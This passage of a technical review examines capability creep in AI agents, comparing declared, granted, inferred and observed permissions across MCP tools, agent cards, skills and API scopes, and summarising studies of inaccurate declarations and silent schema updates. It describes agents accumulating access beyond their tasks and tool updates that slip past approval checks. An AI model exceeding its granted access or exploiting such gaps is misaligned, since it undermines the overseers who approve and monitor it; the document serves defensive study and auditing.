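# Capability creep in deployed AI agents: comparing declared capabilities with observed behaviour

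## What does an AI agent declare, and what counts as capability creep?

Capability creep is the growth of an AI agent's access or activity beyond what its developer declared, what its user approved or what its task needs. Most agents come with a statement of what they can do and what access they need, and logs record what they actually do. If the two differ, the developer may have left something out of the statement, the agent may have changed since someone approved it, or an attacker may be controlling it. The comparison is only as reliable as the statement, and the common kinds of statement differ greatly in who vouches for them.

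An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and acts on other systems to carry them out. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next and changes its surroundings, either through tools or through messages to other agents. "Capability" below means an action the agent's access allows, such as sending mail, rather than the model's skill.

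The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, for example `get_supplier` with `supplier_id` set to 4471. The software around the model (the client, or harness) passes the request to the program that does the work and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step.

Whether the call succeeds depends on several layers of permissions. The operating system limits what the agent's process can access, as Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Maliciousness*, and the harness determines which tools are available and under what conditions. A remote service also checks the credential sent with the call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules on what the agent may and may not do and share them across an organisation. Its permission modes range from one that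 skips every prompt to one that denies anything not approved in advance. The agent's granted permissions are those that every layer allows.

### Four forms of declaration

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is the most widely deployed standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. A client asks it for a list and gets back, for each tool, a name, a text and an input schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments that the tool accepts. An invented tool for preparing payments might look like this:

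```json
{
  "name": "draft_payment",
  "description": "Prepare a supplier payment for a person to approve",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The server's developer writes each tool's declaration. The client and the model both read it, and the model picks tools by their names and descriptions. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers tools, requires servers to validate inputs and control access. It also recommends that clients check results against an output schema if the developer has supplied one. But the schema covers only the structure of the data. The server behind `draft_payment` could draft the payment, pay it and send a copy to a stranger, and every message would still be valid.

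Pelov (2026) identifies four gaps in the November 2025 revision of MCP in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, an Internet-Draft (a working paper for the body that standardises internet protocols, with no official standing). No third party attests that a tool behaves as its developer declared. A schema that accepts any object is valid, so a client cannot tell a completely described tool from a barely described one. Error messages are free text, which a model has to interpret. The declarations carry no version number or digest, so nothing links the description a reviewer approved to the one in force later. The July 2026 revision still lets the tool list change over time, and the fields it gives for a tool include neither a version nor a digest.

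A tool can also carry annotations, which are short hints about its behaviour, such as `readOnlyHint`. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) suggests on its blog that a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking the user, but ask for confirmation before running a destructive one. Clients must treat the hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. This rule is sensible, but it still lets the developer of a trusted server remove a confirmation prompt by labelling a tool read-only.

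Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for agents that hand work to one another, and its form of declaration is the agent card. Here is one for an invented invoice agent:

```json
{
  "name": "Invoice Agent",
  "skills": [{
    "id": "invoice_intake",
    "description": "Read supplier invoices and draft payments",
    "tags": ["invoices", "payments"],
    "examples": ["Draft a payment for the latest paper invoice"]
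  }]
}
```

The agent's developer writes the card, and other agents, or the software that coordinates them, read it to decide where to send a job. Cards exist for discovery and routing, as Red Hat observes in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), and no mechanism in the chain of delegation detects when an agent does something its card doesn't declare. Cards are also written in prose, at the level of a job description, while a log lists individual calls. Comparing the two requires deciding, for example, whether looking up a supplier's bank details falls under "draft payments". Red Hat's testing tool uses a language model to make that decision.

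The `skills` in a card are only headings for what the agent offers. An agent skill, confusingly, is a different thing: a folder with a file of instructions, `SKILL.md`, and often some scripts, which an agent loads to do a particular kind of work. The top of the file can contain a line listing tools:

```yaml
---
name: invoice-intake
description: Extracts totals from PDF invoices. Use when an invoice arrives.
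allowed-tools: Read Bash(pdftotext:*)
---
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* defines `allowed-tools` as an optional, experimental list of tools "pre-approved to run", and support varies from one agent to another. The list does not limit the agent to those tools. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent may use the listed tools without asking for permission while the skill is active, and every other tool remains callable under the user's ordinary settings. So with the skill above loaded, the agent can read files and run `pdftotext` without asking. If the skill's instructions then lead it to upload something with `curl`, the user's ordinary settings apply, as they would without the skill. To block a tool, the user has to write a separate deny rule.

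The line is therefore partly a declaration and partly a grant of permission, written by a skill author who may be a stranger to the user. For skills inside a project folder, Claude Code applies the line only after the user has accepted a dialog about trusting that folder. The field also has no term for reading credentials or environment variables, as Pandey and colleagues point out, so even a scrupulous author cannot declare that access there.

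Last comes the list of API scopes. A scope is a named slice of access to an online service, and a developer might request three of them in a single line:

```
mail.read suppliers.read payments.draft
```

The developer requests scopes, a user or administrator reads the request and consents, and the service issues a token that records the approved scopes. The service then checks the token on each call, so a call to send mail fails if the token holds only `mail.read`. The service enforces the grant, so if the administrator approves five scopes where the developer asked for three, it will honour all five. Scopes are also broad, and `mail.read` typically gives access to the whole mailbox, not just invoices.

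The forms of declaration can interact. An MCP server may show a client only the tools that the client's scopes permit, so two reviewers with different credentials can see different declarations from the same server.

Pelov uses "contract" only for a declaration with commitments to a stable identity, a defined test of conformance and defined consequences when behaviour diverges. The scope list comes closest, since a refused call is at least a consequence. Tool descriptions, agent cards and `allowed-tools` lines are all unverified claims by the developer, and they are often wrong.

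### Declared, granted, inferred and observed

This section distinguishes four sets of actions. The declared set, D, contains the actions, tools or APIs that an agent, tool or skill declares it offers or needs. The granted set, G, is the access that the platform or user has given it. The inferred set, I, contains the actions that inspection of the code and instructions shows are possible, even if the agent never takes them. The observed set, O, contains the actions that logs record while the agent runs. Each comparison between sets is a subtraction. For example, O − D contains everything in O that is not in D.

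I and O can differ greatly. Pandey and colleagues inspected 6,309 skills and ran nearly all of them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Half the skills contained evidence that they could run shell commands, meaning arbitrary commands on the computer, but only about one in twelve was observed using a shell. These figures are compatible because a single session follows only a few of the paths through a skill's instructions and scripts. One group of skills included a setup script that no skill file mentioned, so the test runs never started it. The observed set is therefore a lower bound on what the software can do.

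The record of a skill's observed behaviour can also include actions the skill did not cause. The researchers made control runs for a smaller group of skills, and every control run showed shell commands and reads of environment variables, so it was unclear whether the skill or the host agent was responsible for these actions. There may also be no record, because logging tool use is recommended but not required for clients using the Model Context Protocol.

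An action in O − D was observed but not declared, so the declaration is at least incomplete, which is under-declaration. The cause could be a careless author, a new feature, misuse or a compromise, but the set difference does not show which. Inspection can reveal the same gap before anything runs, as a non-empty I − D.

An action in D − O is declared but never appears in the log. This may be over-declaration, or the agent may have had no reason to take the action that month. For example, an agent that files a tax return in January will look over-declared in June. D − I is better evidence of over-declaration, because it contains the declared actions that inspection found no way for the software to perform.

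Omitting a tool that a skill uses from its `allowed-tools` field misleads the reviewer but leaves the user's confirmation prompts for that tool in place, whereas listing a tool the skill does not need removes the prompts for that tool for no benefit.

G − D is access that the agent was given but did not declare. It does no harm by itself and may never show up in a log, but anyone who takes control of the agent gets it too. A skill's G comes mostly from the user's session, because the skill acts with whatever authority that session already holds. D − G is access that the agent declared but was not given, and people usually notice it quickly because part of the agent's job fails.

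O − G, the set of actions observed without a grant, should be empty. If it isn't, either enforcement failed or the records are wrong. The service may not check scopes on that route, or the agent may have used somebody else's credential. The list of grants may be out of date, or the log may record refused attempts the same way as completed calls. These are faults in the surrounding system, and checking for them comes before forming any theory about the agent.

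These comparisons work only if the sets use the same vocabulary. Pandey and colleagues could compare declarations with inferred capabilities in only five classes of action. They left out credential and environment access because authors had no way to declare it, so including it would have made every skill look under-declared. Sets also don't record quantity, so an agent that sends three messages a month has the same O as one that sends three thousand.

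### The invoice agent, worked through

The invented invoice agent works for a company's accounts office. Its developer declares `mail.read`, `suppliers.read` and `payments.draft`. The administrator has granted those three plus `mail.send` and `files.read`. A reviewer who reads the code finds calls to all five. The agent emails suppliers when an invoice lacks an order number, and it fetches an attachment from shared storage when the file is too large for mail. The log for one month shows calls to all of them except `files.read`.

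| API | Declared (D) | Granted (G) | Inferred (I) | Observed (O) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `mail.read` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `suppliers.read` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `payments.draft` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `mail.send` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `files.read` | no | yes | yes | no |

Four sets give twelve possible subtractions, and five of them leave something behind:

- O − D = {`mail.send`}
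- G − D = {`mail.send`, `files.read`}
- I − D = {`mail.send`, `files.read`}
- G − O = {`files.read`}
- I − O = {`files.read`}

The other seven (D − G, D − I, D − O, G − I, I − G, O − G and O − I) are empty.

`mail.send` is the entry a monitor would report. Based on the code, there could be an innocent explanation, the missing order numbers, but someone could also use the same API to send the company's invoices to an outside address. To tell which happened, a reviewer would need the recipients, times and contents of the messages, none of which are in the table.

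The agent went a month without using `files.read`, but the permission is in the inferred set because the reviewer found code that uses it. Revoking it would make the agent fail on the first oversized attachment, so it is probably better to declare the permission and limit it to one folder. If the reviewer had found no code that used it, revoking it would have been the obvious step.

The empty O − G is mildly reassuring. A working system would produce this result, but it could also mean that the log missed every call made with a second credential. If the log had shown `payments.submit`, which nobody granted, the first step would be to question whoever runs the payment service.

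### Creep and drift

Researchers use "capability creep" and its near synonyms for at least two things. Chu's April 2026 survey uses the term for an agent that accumulates permissions or access over successive tool calls until it holds more than any single task requires. Each call is authorised, and only their combined effect is excessive, which Chu calls semantic privilege escalation.

Pelov's draft, from July 2026, has the word "drift", with a two-part definition. Drift is a divergence between a capability's observed behaviour and its declared interface, or a change to the declaration after somebody has relied on it. No accumulation is necessary. A tool that begins returning dates in a new format has drifted without gaining any access. (Chu also writes of drift, but means harmful behaviour that builds up gradually from exposure to biased surroundings, with no single malicious input behind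 it.)

Whether the invoice agent shows capability creep depends on the definition. Chu's definition does not apply if an administrator granted `mail.send` and `files.read` in one decision, because the agent then accumulated nothing step by step. Pelov's definition is about individual tools, but applied to a whole agent it would include `mail.send`, which the agent used without a declaration. It would exclude `files.read`, because an unused permission is not behaviour.

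Below, "capability creep" has the broader meaning given at the start, covering both access and activity that exceed what was declared, approved or needed. "Drift" keeps Pelov's meaning. Under the broad definition, whether something counts as creep depends on which of those three standards is used. Both of the invoice agent's extra permissions are creep relative to the declaration, but neither is creep relative to what the administrator approved. `mail.send` is arguably fine relative to what the task needs, while the answer for `files.read` depends on how often large attachments arrive.

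The declaration can also change. If the developer adds `mail.send` to it next month, O − D becomes empty although the agent behaves exactly as before. The second half of Pelov's definition covers this case, which a reviewer can detect only by keeping a copy of the old declaration.

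## How accurate are the capabilities that agents, tools and skills declare?

Developers often declare too much or too little. In two large studies from 2026, roughly one MCP tool in nine had a description that didn't match its code, and nearly four in five of the agent skills that listed any tools left out necessary ones, included unnecessary ones, or both. Both figures come from language models that read the code, so their reliability depends on how well the researchers checked the models' work. The MCP study's checks were much more thorough.

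### Seven ways for a tool description to be wrong

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared tool descriptions with the code behind them. They treat a tool's name and input schema as part of its description, because the agent's model sees all three when it picks a tool and never sees the code. They then separate what a tool does for its caller (Φ) from its effects on the surrounding system (Ψ). A tool is inconsistent if

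```
(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act)  or  (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

where "claim" marks what the description conveys and "act" marks what the code does. The functions have to match exactly, but the side effects only have to match in one direction: every effect of the code must appear in the description. So a description that promises a missing function breaks the rule, while one that warns of a file write that never happens does not. For anyone worried about hidden access that seems the right way round, since a needless warning does little damage.

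The author's intent plays no part in the definition. A trap set by an attacker counts, and so does a description that nobody revised after an update. The researchers divide the inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with variations on an invented file-search tool:

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage and merges the matches |
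| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the search folder |
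| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the query to a remote server |

In the set notation used earlier, undeclared functionality and undeclared side effects fall in I − D, and overclaimed functionality falls in D − I. Misclaimed functionality adds at least one element to each set.

The subtypes overlap. An undisclosed search of cloud storage also sends the query off the machine, so the example in the first row could also belong in the last. Ambiguity fits the formula poorly, because the formula assumes that a description has one definite meaning and "Process local files" has none. That description is arguably useless rather than false. The researchers count each case under one primary subtype, so the total is more reliable than the breakdown by subtype.

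### How the checker reaches a verdict

Their program, DCIChecker, works in two stages and never runs the tool.

In the first stage, it scans a server's source code for the four common ways of registering a tool in Python and extracts each tool's description and entry function. It then follows calls from the entry function into the project's other functions, up to three levels deep, and collects these functions in a "code bundle". It also adds a list of sensitive calls, such as network requests, reads of environment variables and launches of other programs. The bundle includes an argument's value if it is a constant, such as a web address, but only a placeholder if the code computes it at run time.

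Tracing calls three levels deep is enough for most tools. Shi and colleagues report call depth for 9,975 tools. About 84% of these finished their local calls within two levels, and only 4.7% of the calls at the third level led to further functions in the same project. But 43% of the calls at that level led into external libraries, which the checker doesn't open. The checker could therefore miss a tool that leaks data through a third-party package. It could also miss one that assembles the destination address while running.

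In the second stage, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the description with the bundle. Because the phrasing of a question biases a model's answer, Shi and colleagues ask it twice. The direct prompt casts the model as a specialist in finding consistent pairs, and the reverse prompt as a specialist in finding inconsistent ones. Both prompts supply the same list of subtypes, and the model returns a label and its reasons each time. If the two labels agree, down to the subtype, the checker accepts them. Otherwise, a third prompt presents both sets of reasons and instructs the model to examine the code for itself, separate real violations from trivial ones and decide.

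This might look like a fussy way of asking one question. The researchers tested the parts separately on 400 real tools that they had also labelled by hand, and the effect of the phrasing was enormous:

| Method | Tools flagged | Correctly flagged | Inconsistent tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 97 | 93 | 104 |
| Reverse prompt only | 250 | 197 | 0 |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 | 5 |

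The paper gives percentages for the single prompts, and the counts are calculated from them. With the same model and code, the direct prompt missed more than half of the inconsistent tools, while the reverse prompt missed none but raised 53 false alarms. Anyone who checks declarations by asking a model one question should expect errors like these, and whether they are missed inconsistencies or false alarms will depend on the wording.

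### What the checker found

Shi and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python, the language used by nearly 40% of working MCP servers. Of these tools, 17,030 had a description to audit, and the checker judged 1,907 of those (11.2%) inconsistent. The paper's headline figure of 9.93% uses all 19,200 tools as the denominator.

The other 2,170 tools had no description. The Python software kit for MCP can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, so a developer who writes no comment may publish a tool with no description, perhaps without noticing. If a missing description counts as a failure to declare, about 21% of the tools failed one way or the other.

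Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, and just 183 servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools. Inconsistent tools on the same server also tend to share the same fault, which the researchers attribute to shared habits and templates. On servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common fault. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure can't fall below half on a server with only two inconsistent tools.

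Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. The four kinds of mismatched function together made up 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the remaining 24.8%. Each case counts only once, under its primary subtype, so the true share of tools with an undeclared side effect is probably higher.

Overclaiming often makes a task fail without exposing anyone's data. One tool with the description "Process some data" only inserted two values into a fixed sentence, so an agent that relied on it would fail at its task. Shi and colleagues class this case as ambiguous. But a description can also overclaim a safeguard. One tool for a cryptocurrency exchange was described as requiring the user to approve each order, but the code submitted the order directly. Another was described as executing SQL "safely" on a salaries database, but it ran any command it received and committed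 the changes. A third was described as converting a local PDF to text, but it uploaded the file to an outside service to do it. The researchers class all three as overclaimed functionality, with a side effect as a second label. Each description would mislead a reviewer about the tool's access at least as badly as an omission would.

In other, plainer cases, a tool advertised for local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates, and a tool that was supposed to echo a message appended a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. The second may well be leftover debugging code, but it still exposes the key.

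None of these rates account for how often people use each tool. An unfinished hobby project counts as much as a server with a million users, so the 35% figure describes catalogues rather than actual use. An agent with a few well-maintained servers might never encounter an inconsistent tool.

Studies find more faults when they define inaccuracy more broadly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked 10,831 MCP servers for poor documentation of any kind and found wrong explanations of parameters in 3,449 servers and missing descriptions of return values in 3,093. Few of these faults conceal what a tool can access, but they do affect which tools an agent uses, as discussed below.

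### How many inconsistent tools did it miss?

Shi and colleagues report that 96.00% of the real tools the checker flagged were inconsistent (precision), and that it flagged 97.46% of the inconsistent tools (recall). Only the precision figure applies to the full set of tools, because of how the researchers chose the 400 tools they labelled.

The researchers randomly picked 200 tools that the checker had judged inconsistent and 200 that it had judged consistent. Two of them then examined each tool's description and code, and a third settled disagreements. Eight of the "inconsistent" verdicts and five of the "consistent" ones were wrong. The checker had therefore detected 192 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, or 97.46%.

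But half of the sample comes from the flagged group, which made up only 11% of the audited tools. There were 15,123 tools in the group judged consistent, nearly eight times as many as in the flagged group. An error rate of 2.5% in the larger group adds up:

| | Labelled sample | All audited tools |
|---|---|---|
| Judged inconsistent | 200, with 192 correct | 1,907, with about 1,831 correct |
| Judged consistent | 200, with 5 wrong | 15,123, with about 378 wrong |
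| Recall | 192 / 197 = 97.5% | 1,831 / 2,209 ≈ 83% |

So the checker probably misses about one inconsistent tool in six rather than one in forty. This estimate is rough because it is based on five errors out of 200. The 95% interval for that error rate is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which implies roughly 120 to 870 missed tools and a recall of 68% to 94%. Even 94% is below the published figure.

The correction matters more for using the checker as a gate than for estimating prevalence. Removing the false alarms and adding the missed cases raises the share of inconsistent tools from 11.2% to about 13%. But if the checker were used to approve tools, roughly one in forty of those it labelled "consistent" would still have a misleading description.

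The published counts imply that all five misses occurred in arbitration, because the reverse prompt flagged all 197 inconsistent tools in the sample. The third prompt settled 153 disputes and dismissed 50 of them, five wrongly. Human labellers found no errors among the 150 tools that both earlier prompts had classed as consistent. If this pattern holds, a reviewer with limited time should read the dismissed disputes first, since about one in ten would be a real inconsistency.

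The same sampling problem affects the comparison with other programs. The researchers reimplemented MCPDiff, an earlier program for comparing descriptions with code, and their version found 90 of the 197 inconsistent tools. Four general security scanners found between 5 and 50. Nearly all of the 197 were in the sample because DCIChecker had flagged them, so the comparison could barely measure whether the other programs catch inconsistencies that DCIChecker misses. The gap is wide enough that DCIChecker is probably still the best of the group at finding inconsistent tools, a job the security scanners weren't built for.

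A second test avoids the problem. The researchers took 280 tools with accurate descriptions and used a model to make an inconsistent version of each, 40 for every subtype, with a person choosing among the model's attempts. DCIChecker caught 263 of the 280. It missed 14 of the 40 ambiguous descriptions, which is unsurprising because vagueness is hard to define, but only three of the other 240. These artificial cases are probably more clear-cut than real ones, so 94% on this test doesn't contradict an estimate of 83% on real tools.

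### What skill authors pre-approve

The evidence on agent skills comes from Pandey and colleagues' inspection of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, discussed earlier. A skill can list its pre-approved tools in an `allowed-tools` line. Of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could parse, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools, so the rest had no declaration to check.

The researchers compared each of the 770 lists with the capabilities they had inferred from the skill's files:

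| Result | Skills | Share of 770 |
|---|---|---|
| List matches the files | 166 | 22% |
| Under-declared only | 300 | 39% |
| Over-declared only | 147 | 19% |
| Both at once | 157 | 20% |

In total, 457 skills (59%) under-declared and 304 (39%) over-declared. Because 157 skills did both, those shares and the 22% that matched add up to 120%. A skill belongs in both groups if, for example, it pre-approves file reading that it never needs and runs a shell script that it didn't list.

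The capabilities that authors left out were mostly shell commands and network access, while those they listed unnecessarily were mostly file reading. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, since reading a file is a concrete thing to name, while a shell or an outbound connection is diffuse. That seems right, and it suggests that authors are hardly to blame for some of the omissions. For example, a script that contacts a server through a programming library doesn't use any tool that an author would naturally think to list.

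The researchers inferred each skill's capabilities by having a language model read every file in the skill and label what it found in free text. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 for 5,791 skills and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the rest. The models produced 70 distinct labels, which the researchers later grouped into eleven classes. Five of those classes can be compared with an `allowed-tools` line.

Unlike Shi and colleagues, they report no error rate for this step. People read 140 randomly chosen skills in full, but they were looking for malicious skills that the scanner had passed as harmless. Nobody measured how often the model wrongly concluded that a skill could run a shell command. Each such mistake could make an accurate declaration look incomplete, so frequent mistakes would inflate the 59%.

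Three of the paper's five authors work at Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner. The company sells inspection of skills, so it benefits from evidence that skill authors' declarations can't be trusted. The paper's authors disclose the affiliation, and add that no third party has evaluated the scanner and that no external ground truth existed to test it against. The scanner's prompts and scoring rules are proprietary, and the full scan results are not public. These limits don't justify discarding the figures, but an independent count would be more useful than a larger one from the same scanner.

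Test runs partly support this. Of the skills that declare capabilities, 91 used at least one comparable capability during a sandbox session, and 54 of those (also 59%, probably by coincidence) used one that their author hadn't declared. Some of those actions may have come from the host agent rather than the skill.

The two marketplaces differ so much that the overall figures describe neither well. Of the 388 ClawHub skills that declared tools (17.7% of 2,196), 88% under-declared them. Of the 382 skillsmp skills that declared tools (9.9% of 3,865), only 31% under-declared them.

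Calculated from the percentages, 340 of the 457 under-declared skills came from ClawHub and 117 from skillsmp. At least 99 skillsmp skills must have over-declared, and the number could be well above 117, so it isn't clear that under-declaration is the more common error there. A few publishers with many skills may also be skewing the rates. One contributed 266 of the 6,309 skills, and if such a publisher reuses the same header for all its skills, a single mistake is counted hundreds of times.

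### Why authors leave things out

Earlier research on software permissions mostly found the opposite error, with software requesting permissions it didn't need. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) used a tool called Stowaway to measure this in Android apps. According to Pandey and colleagues, later studies found the same tendency in browser extensions and in skills for Amazon's Alexa.

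They attribute the reversal to enforcement. An Android app could not use a permission it hadn't requested, so a developer who forgot one would see the app fail, probably in testing, and add it. But an app worked just as well with permissions it didn't need, so developers didn't notice the extra requests and left them in.

Listing too many or too few tools in `allowed-tools` causes no failure, because the agent can still call an unlisted tool. Neither error gets corrected, and omitting a tool takes less effort than listing one. If this explanation is right, skill authors are no more careless than the Android developers were, but they don't see a failure when they omit something.

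This explanation is plausible, but the marketplace figures don't fit it well. The field works the same way wherever a skill comes from, so if the lack of enforcement were the main cause, under-declaration should dominate on both marketplaces. It does on ClawHub, but on skillsmp more than two thirds of the declaring skills did not under-declare. Something else must matter a good deal, perhaps templates or the kinds of skill people publish on each marketplace, but Pandey and colleagues don't determine what it is.

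Unlike over-declaration, under-declaration is arguably not a mistake in many cases, because the specification doesn't ask authors for a complete account of what the skill can do. An author who lists file reading but leaves out the shell may want the user to confirm each shell command, and the study counts that careful choice as under-declaration. The 59% is therefore a good measure of how badly a reviewer would go wrong by reading the line as an inventory, but it doesn't reliably show how many authors misunderstood the line.

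MCP descriptions aren't enforced either, but their most common single error is overclaiming, probably because they serve a different purpose for their authors, which is to get the tool chosen. Wang and colleagues altered tool descriptions and measured the effect on a model's choices. Changes in how well a description covered the tool's function had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by changes in accuracy (8.8%). When several servers offered the same function, a server whose description met the researchers' quality standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%.

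The model doesn't have access to the code, so it can't distinguish a complete description from one that only looks complete. A developer who describes a planned feature as if it existed would presumably gain the same advantage. Shi and colleagues suspect that many overclaims describe features that developers hoped to add but never implemented.

Whether developers declare too much or too little seems to depend on what the declaration does for them. Android permission requests unlocked access, and developers asked for more than they needed. MCP descriptions attract calls, and developers overstate what their tools can do. An `allowed-tools` line only saves the user some clicks, and most skill authors leave it out. This interpretation draws on a handful of studies with different methods, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, skill authors would start to over-declare if platforms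 began to block unlisted tools.

### Can an agent state what it needs?

If developers' declarations are unreliable, the agent could write its own for each task, naming the access it needs before it starts and then staying within that limit. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models can do this. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires.

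The AuthBench benchmark has 120 realistic tasks for a coding agent working in a terminal. The model sees the instruction and the environment and writes a policy specifying which files the agent may read, write or execute. The benchmark includes human-reviewed reference permissions, as well as programs that check whether the task succeeds under the policy and whether an attack does.

The researchers found that frontier models often left out permissions that the chain of commands required and also granted access that was unnecessary or sensitive. For example, a model asked to repair a failing test might leave out the configuration file that the test program reads and still grant access to a folder of passwords. Changing how strict the model is overall wouldn't fix both errors, because a stricter model would break more tasks and a more generous one would expose more files.

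Extra reasoning didn't help either. It made each model more consistent in how it failed. Some models produced broad policies that left sensitive files exposed, and others produced narrow policies that broke the task.

Yan and colleagues blame the use of a single pass, in which the model has to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one at the same time. They split the work into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists every permission it might need, then checks each one and removes any that have no basis in the task or are too sensitive. On sensitive tasks, this raised success by up to 15.8% for the models that had tended to be strict, and it made attacks less successful against every model tested. Like DCIChecker's paired prompts, the method improved the model's judgements by making it argue each side separately.

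(A different benchmark has the same name. The AuthBench in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses 100 tasks and 634 adversarial tool calls to test whether an authorisation system blocks calls that a task doesn't warrant.)

Models have similar trouble when they set permissions for other agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) covers a main agent that delegates subtasks and decides which tools and files each subagent can use. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) was 59.9% for tools and 35.4% for files. After training on examples with explicit permissions for each step, these figures rose to 73.3% and 59.5%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Tighter permissions evidently needn't reduce performance, although about two fifths of the file access was still unnecessary.

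Larger models also have this problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarises results from FORTIS, a benchmark of excess privilege in agent skills. Ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege on the benchmark.

All of these scores assume that the right answer is known, but sometimes there are several. A task may be possible with either of two permissions, each of which also allows something that the other doesn't. Least privilege then gives no reason to prefer one, because neither is smaller than the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) measures how often this happens, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had more than one smallest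 sufficient set of permissions. For Google's services, the share was 3.2%. The alternative sets always authorised different operations.

For those tasks, a checker with a single reference list will mark some valid declarations as wrong. Somebody has to decide which surplus operations the organisation would rather risk, and that decision isn't in the code or the task description.

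## How does an agent's access grow after it has been approved?

An agent's access can grow without anybody deciding to grant more. Developers update its tools, sometimes letting the tools accept inputs they used to reject. Permissions stay active after the step that needed them. An agent can also combine permitted calls to produce a result that nobody would have permitted. In each case the original approval still stands, so most software does not request a new one.

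### An update that breaks nothing

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run terminal commands and edit files on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted two arguments, `command` and `timeout_ms`, and rejected any others. Version 0.1.35 added a third, `shell`, which could be any string. In their release notes, *wonderwhy-er/DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, the developers presented it as a convenience for Windows users, who could now switch easily between PowerShell and Command Prompt. The same release began blocking potentially dangerous commands by default, so the developers were evidently trying to make the tool safer.

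*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses this release to show why compatibility is the wrong test. Every call that was valid before the update was still valid and just as safe after it. The risk comes from the new calls, because a user may have approved the tool along with a rule about `command` that was written for one shell. For instance, a rule that blocks `rm` stops the usual way of deleting files in bash, but the agent can now choose PowerShell and use `Remove-Item`.

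A tool's argument is called authority-bearing if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how code runs. Examples are `shell` and `webhookUrl`, an address to which a server sends data. `limit` is not authority-bearing because it only caps the number of results.

Most users would probably not be told if a tool gained access after they had approved it. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP products at the end of September 2026. They ran four against a test server that widened a file-reading tool mid-session, and relied on source code or documentation for the others. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine asked for approval again. VS Code, for example, tied approval to the tool's name, and the scanner mcp-scan compared only the tool's description. Vercel's AI SDK could report that a tool had changed, but only if the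 developer had enabled that check. The other two products were Claude Desktop and Cursor, whose documentation described no such check and whose behaviour the researchers could not observe.

MCP servers are often updated after they are published. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared versions of the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had more than one. Just over half (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or network addresses, and among those the median time to the first change was under a day. Kraishan classes 40.6% of the servers as having changed silently, but most of these had new descriptions, which may often have differed only in wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) whose remote address moved to a different host under the same name are more concerning. Most of these moves were surely routine migrations, as Kraishan accepts, but neither the registry nor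 an installed client has a way to distinguish a migration from a takeover.

The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't show how often input schemas widened. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) follows MCP servers across releases and finds that the average numbers of tools and parameters both trend upwards.

### When does an update add authority?

Let [S] be the set of calls that an input schema S accepts. An update from S to S′ is backward compatible if every old call remains valid:

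```
[S] ⊆ [S′]
```

Ameur and colleagues propose a separate condition, non-amplification:

```
π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]
```

K is the set of inputs that carry authority, and π_K gives the combinations of values that those inputs can take across all accepted calls. An update satisfies non-amplification, meaning it adds no authority, if it allows no new value or combination of values for those inputs. Compatibility separately requires that the update not shrink the set of valid calls.

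An absent input counts as a value, written ⊥, because the server then decides what to use instead. In Desktop Commander's old schema, ⊥ was the only possible value of `shell`. The new schema also allows any string, so the condition fails. If an update makes an optional input required, old calls that omitted it stop working but no new value becomes possible, so the update is incompatible but adds no authority.

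Combinations of inputs matter because whether one input is required can depend on another. Suppose a tool requires either `id` or `full_path`, and an update drops the requirement. Either input could already be omitted if the other was given, so checking one input at a time would find nothing new. But now both can be omitted, and the server has to pick a target without them.

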